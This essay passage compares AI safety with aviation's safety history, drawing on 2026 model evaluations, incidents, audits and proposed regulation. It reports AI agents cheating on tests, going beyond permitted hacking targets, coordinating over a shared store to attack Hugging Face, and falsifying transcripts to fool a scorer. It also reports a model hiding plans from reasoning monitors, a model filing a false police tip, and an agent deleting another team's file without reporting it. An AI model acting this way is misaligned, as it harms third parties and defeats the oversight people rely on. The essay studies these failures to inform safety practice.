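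The time available may also be shrinking. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that an analysis published in November 2026 found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

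Barak also argues that AI has no single outcome to count, the way aviation can count safe landings. A general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as people can, including helping a criminal, spreading false information or acting harmfully on its own. Aviation's measures of safety disagreed even though they all counted crashes or deaths, and AI's testers must first choose which kinds of failure to count.

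TIME's editors replied to LeCun in a note printed inside his interview, pointing out that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The full toll was higher, since the note leaves out crews and the many thousands who died in military accidents. Someone can accept LeCun's account of how airliners became safe and still think that so many deaths would be unacceptable a second time.

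### What the tests of successive models found

Nobody publishes an AI equivalent of deaths per passenger-mile. Instead, testers measure how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of tasks, and some have run the same test on successive models.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives the best evidence for the optimists in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Anthropic uses one AI model to try to lure the model under test into bad behaviour, for instance with a scenario in which developers will shut it down unless it harms someone. Another model then grades the transcript. Leike was worried in early 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and error began to cheat and lie more, but the next versions improved quickly. He adds that researchers can still read and understand what today's models do, and that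 aligning models which surpass human understanding is unsolved.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, asked models to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code without leaving the permitted area. An automated monitor flagged runs in which a model tried a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the answer, though it probably missed some. Every model cheated at times, and when researchers asked about it afterwards, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

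OpenAI built its own test after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company's computers. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the target they have permission to attack, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models can also be compared by how much of their reasoning they write out, because monitoring programs read that text for signs of bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra writes out less than its predecessors did, according to the newsletter Transformer.

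| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in Anthropic's audits | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Much better |
| Runs with attempted cheating (AISI) | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; GPT-5.5: 11.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | None clear |
| Going beyond the permitted target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | Much better |
| Written reasoning that monitors can read (Transformer) | GPT-5.6 Sol: more | GPT-6 Astra: less | Worse |

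With 475 runs per model, chance alone could produce the differences between the three rates in the British test. But according to Forkast, METR detected more cheating by the newest of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any public model it had tested before. These two competent testers probably reached different results because they gave the model different tasks.

OpenAI's fall from 48 percent to zero is impressive, but it measures the fault that had just caused a public incident, where a developer would concentrate its effort. The drop in written reasoning appeared in the same new model, and customers have little reason to complain about it.

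### Does more capability bring more safety?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives 20 models from different developers the same 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which each model cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

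| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable systems, and their models got the seven best scores, which partly fits the idea that capability brings safety. But the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, a wider spread than the 42-fold gap in risk between airlines in 1995. The British testers found no clear trend with capability and concluded that how a developer trains a model makes a large difference. This suggests that safety improves when a developer works on it, which is a weaker claim than that safety comes with capability.

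Fixed tests can also make capable models look safer than they are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models misbehave mostly on tasks near the limit of their ability. Suppose a model cheats on 2 percent of the tasks it can do and 30 percent of those it can't. If an old version can do half of the test's tasks and a new version can do nine-tenths, the measured cheating rate falls from 16 percent to about 5 percent, even though the new version is just as likely to cheat on tasks it can't do.

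| | Old version | New version, same test | New version, harder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Overall cheating rate | 16% | 4.8% | 16% |

The test shows a threefold improvement, although the model's tendency to cheat hasn't changed. Once customers give the new model harder work, it cheats as often as the old one did. The numbers are invented, but the effect resembles that of aircraft speed on deaths per passenger-mile. OpenAI's test partly avoids this problem because an impossible task stays impossible for a stronger model.

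The Redwood essay, from spring 2026, also suggests that commercial pressure will fix the faults customers can see. It describes models that stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. It gives a 70 percent chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on the kind of work it describes. But it expects similar faults to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

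Newer models are also harder to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, but could sometimes hide its plans from the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers told it to. It also mentioned far more often that it might be in a test, according to Transformer, so the outside testers at Apollo Research doubted how much their results showed. De Havilland's test cabin misled its makers because an earlier test had strengthened it. A model that behaves better because it recognises a test would mislead its developers in a similar way. Leike's team found that this effect was small for Claude Opus 4.5, but he could not vouch for other companies' models.

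### Safe because they are weak

Anthropic's estimate of the danger has risen slightly as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings one step higher, as low, while allowing that the evidence might still support "very low". It starts from the claim that the models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, and it lists a sudden change in that ability as a limitation.

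Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

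Early aircraft were safe in some of the same ways. Airmail biplanes were slow enough to land in a field when an engine failed. Faster airliners lost that protection, so engineers had to make them able to keep flying after an engine failure. If METR is right, AI developers will lose their main protection as models improve, and they won't have a replacement unless they build one first.

### AI on aviation's four tests

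The accident rate test gives a mixed result. Developers have sharply reduced several faults that they can name and measure, but other measures have stayed flat or worsened. The best evidence covers only about a year and a half, roughly as long as American airlines' safe run in 1939 and 1940, which was probably partly luck.

Nobody can apply the toll test properly, because nobody counts the total harm from AI. The arithmetic is the same as for traffic, except that each failure can also become more costly:

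$$\text{harm} = \text{tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{average cost of a failure}$$

If customers give a new agent 20 times as many tasks as the old one, and each failure does twice as much harm because the work matters more, the failure rate would have to fall 40-fold to keep total harm constant. Barak's later essay, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. He writes that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, also saw concrete harms, such as crimes committed with AI's help, become more visible in a year of rapid progress.

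Developers have some safeguards in place before a capability spreads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived testers at record rates, and Anthropic removed most of that behaviour before release, according to Leike. But OpenAI built its test for agents that go beyond their permitted targets only after agents had done so in the real world. Both patterns also appeared in aviation, often in the same decade.

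Huang gives the one good example for the claim that safety made AI's growth possible. Training on human feedback made chatbots less likely to give offensive or useless answers, and a company could hardly have sold them to the public without it. As with the lights on the night mail route, the method came before the growth. But the training also made the models more useful, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from safety. Reliable agents could have a similar effect, since a company gains little from using an agent if it has to recheck everything the agent does.

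## Which conditions behind aviation's record hold for AI?

Flying became safer partly because people could find out why aircraft crashed and change later aircraft. That depended on six conditions, which the table compares with those for AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People noticed failures, and evidence survived | Almost always | Evidence often survives, but developers can take months to notice a failure |
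| One failure did limited harm | Yes | True so far, with no known upper limit |
| Causes stayed the same while engineers studied them | Yes | Partly, because a model may behave differently under test |
| Designs changed slowly enough for experience to build up | Clearly only in the jet age | No, except for common faults |
| People at risk could refuse | Passengers could, but military crews could not | Customers can, but third parties can't |
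| Outsiders could investigate and publish | Yes, with legal powers, from the 1930s | Mostly only with the developer's permission |

Two incidents from 2026 provide much of the evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The test makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible.

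On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

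Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran their own code on its servers before the company cut them off on 13 July.

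Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI then shut down the research prototype that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. It also slowed its development of frontier models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). These steps were partly equivalent to grounding the Comet.

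OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch.

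On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

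The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, so no detective had acted on it. They still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

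### Do people notice the failures?

Nobody can overlook an airliner crash for long. AI developers have overlooked serious failures for days or months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August |

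Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes the January case. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Fortune (2026). The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The larger search found no further case as severe.

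Once somebody knows where to look, the evidence from an AI agent is better than what the Comet investigators had. They trawled the sea for pieces of cabin, whereas a transcript lists the agent's commands in order, often with its reasoning. Murdick and Vogel (2025) called for such a recorder in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*. Developers already record their own tests this way, but they decide who may read the transcripts.

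An AI agent can also falsify the transcript of its own actions, whereas metal can't alter its fracture marks. The Hugging Face agents developed a way to run one command while the record showed another, and METR found signs of it in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were all small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's staff. That overstates the evidence, because in the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the scorer, though the altered records could also have misled a person.

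### Can anyone find the cause?

The Farnborough engineers could study the Comet in a water tank because its cabin cracked the same way there as in the air. AI developers have a better test, because they can restart a model from any point in a transcript, change one detail and see how the model responds.

Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its break-ins to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic then published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis.

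Developers can also repeat a test as often as their budget allows, whereas the Farnborough team had only one cabin to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an evaluation by the AI Security Institute. With 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent, but 4,300 runs would narrow the estimate to within about one percentage point.

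But repetition shows how often a model misbehaves, but not why. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR also could not run the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. And unlike an aircraft cabin, a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### How much harm can one failure do?

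An airliner crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground. The worst American accident before 1959, over the Grand Canyon, killed 128. Because no single crash could be vastly worse than the rest, counting crashes gave a fair idea of the total danger.

The same failure can happen in many copies of an AI model at once. When the Hugging Face attack began, 533 agents had already been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 third parties installed it, according to SecurityWeek.

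The actual damage has been small. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases in its October report as minimal. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI attribute the limited damage to luck.

The record of incidents can't settle how bad the worst case would be. Suppose that AI causes 1,000 incidents a year costing $1 million each, and that there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The ordinary incidents cost $1 billion a year and the disaster adds an average of $5 billion, so it accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm. But the chance of getting through 50 years without it is

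$$0.995^{50} \approx 0.78$$

If most of the danger from AI came from a rare disaster, fifty years of careful accident statistics would probably miss most of it. The fifty-year figure is invented, and people who think such a disaster is impossible would set its probability at zero. They disagree with people who fear one mostly about that probability, which can't be estimated from incident records. Nobody had to estimate such a probability in aviation, so engineers could rely on learning from crashes.

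### Does experience build up?

Downer attributes modern airliners' reliability to designs that changed slowly while fleets built up experience. AI models change much faster. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, whereas some airlines flew the DC-3 for decades. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that audit findings can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

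Heavy use makes up for some of this. As with aircraft systems, it takes about three billion failure-free trials to show that a fault is rarer than one in a billion, and a model that does 100 million tasks a day would complete that many in a month. But that assumes somebody notices every failure. If monitors catch one failure in ten, the same confidence takes ten months, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. The slow detection of failures in 2026 therefore also limits how much developers can learn from use.

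Fast change also has an advantage, because developers can fix software much faster than a flawed aircraft, as former US Air Force flight test engineer Michael O'Connor notes. After its incidents, Anthropic built a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A developer can install a fix like this on all its systems at once. By contrast, the DC-10's cargo door failed again nearly 21 months after its first failure because nobody had made sure that every aircraft got the repair.

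A model can also become more capable without a new design, much as an airliner would if the airline fitted bigger engines after an inspector had approved it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that letting a model reason for longer, or giving it tools and a memory, adds abilities after training. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but this threshold does not count the computing power used to run the model afterwards. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can get.

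### Can the people at risk refuse?

Passengers who lost confidence in the Fokker F-10A helped drive it out of service, and businesses can likewise stop buying an unreliable AI agent.

But Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test, and the Philadelphia police had not asked Claude for anything. Brundage and colleagues write that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear consequences that they have little ability to examine or contest. Aviation also harmed bystanders, as when aircraft sometimes crashed into houses, but nearly all of its victims were on board.

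Military flying is a closer parallel to AI than airline flying is. It had no paying customers who could leave, and its accident rate stayed far above the airlines'. The main incidents of 2026 happened in developers' or testers' own evaluations, often with safeguards switched off. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. So customers put much less pressure on testing than on the finished product.

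Courts may create pressure for testing instead. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Who can investigate and publish?

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. Greenblatt (2026) called the inquiry "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

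| | American air accident investigators from 1940 | METR at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | By law | By OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | Any civil accident | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set |
| Evidence | Power to call witnesses and demand documents | What OpenAI agreed to share |
| Publication | The board decided | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

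The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions without an explicit note. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. A government board would not have this worry because it does not depend on companies' invitations.

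The researchers also depended on the company's technology, because there was far too much material for three people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up about 5 percent of the attackers. Semafor reports that one analysis agent failed to identify the use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. The Bureau of Air Commerce was similarly judging its own radio beam when it investigated Senator Cutting's 1935 crash.

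AI developers have still been more open than American aviation officials were at a similar stage. In 1929 the Commerce Department refused to explain individual crashes. METR published its report 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the attack, while the Comet inquiry's report appeared 13 months after the crash off Elba. Anthropic has since commissioned a broader METR investigation, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, according to SecurityWeek.

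Anthropic's October report shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, because naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but without the names outsiders mostly cannot check whether the impact was in fact minimal. The Philadelphia case is easier to judge because the police described it themselves.

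AI also lacks a protection that aviation had under the 1934 law, which kept the government's findings on crashes out of lawsuits. Without a similar rule, the fear of being sued gives AI companies a reason to share less. But such a rule can make it harder for victims to prove their case.

### What would AI borrow from aviation?

James Higgins, in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, proposes a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Industry, labour and government formed that team in 1997, and its members agreed that airlines would not compete on safety. The team studies data from routine flights and anonymous reports for which nobody is punished, to find dangers before they cause accidents. Higgins would also give every AI product a button that sends a user's report to both the company and a shared safety body.

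A button would catch mistakes that users see, but it would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had no users. Confidential reports from developers' staff would be more useful in such cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have the worst cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but they can include only what somebody has discovered and disclosed. For example, the OECD's incident monitor added *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) a month after Anthropic announced the break-ins.

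O'Connor recommends testing AI systems the way test pilots test aircraft. Pilots start with the conditions that engineers understand best, such as taxiing and one short circuit of the airfield. They then move towards the limits of speed and height in small steps, and continue only if each step is safe. OpenAI could have applied this to its hacking tests by starting with a few agents on small budgets and reading their transcripts before adding more. O'Connor accepts that the limits of an AI system are harder to map, since the same input can produce different outputs.

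Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts with access to confidential information, and define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want a separate body to supervise the auditors, because a company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

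Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined how the aviation industry was adopting AI. Hunt found that companies were cautious about using it where lives depended on it, and saw little sign of a race to lower standards. That is encouraging about competition in general, but these companies already had strict regulators and decades of experience with crashes, so the study can't show how companies without either would behave.

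### What is already law?

The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents broke out. If they are right, the law does not cover the stage at which the worst incidents have happened.

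The United States has no federal equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
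| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for people who can't refuse the risk, because it would let a company like Hugging Face claim damages from a developer. Choosing the Commerce Department repeats the arrangement of 1926, which Congress ended in 1938 after concluding that the regulator could not investigate itself.

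Arnold and Llerena therefore want a separate federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The investigator could demand documents and testimony, and the law would protect some confidential information. They point out that no American agency now has both the authority and the expertise to do this.

### How long did the institutions take?

How quickly AI has been regulated compared with aviation depends on the starting points chosen. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is more comparable to the start of regular airline service than to the Wright brothers' first flight, because people had already worked on AI for decades. Counting aviation from the first flight makes AI regulation look fast.

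| | US aviation, from the first flight (December 1903) | US aviation, from year-round passenger service (March 1925) | AI, from ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with power over products | 22 years 8 months | 1 year 5 months | EU: 3 years 8 months; US: none after 4 years |
| Separate accident investigator with legal powers | 34 years 8 months | 13 years 5 months | US: none after 4 years |

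If we count from the start of regular passenger service, the United States regulated flying much sooner than it is regulating frontier AI. It took another twelve years to separate accident investigation from regulation, so it could still take that step just as quickly, or faster, for AI.

Comparing aviation and AI by calendar time also misses a difference in scale. American airlines flew only 3 million passenger-miles in 1927, so few people were exposed to the risk while the first regulator learned its job. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and developers had replaced their best models several times.
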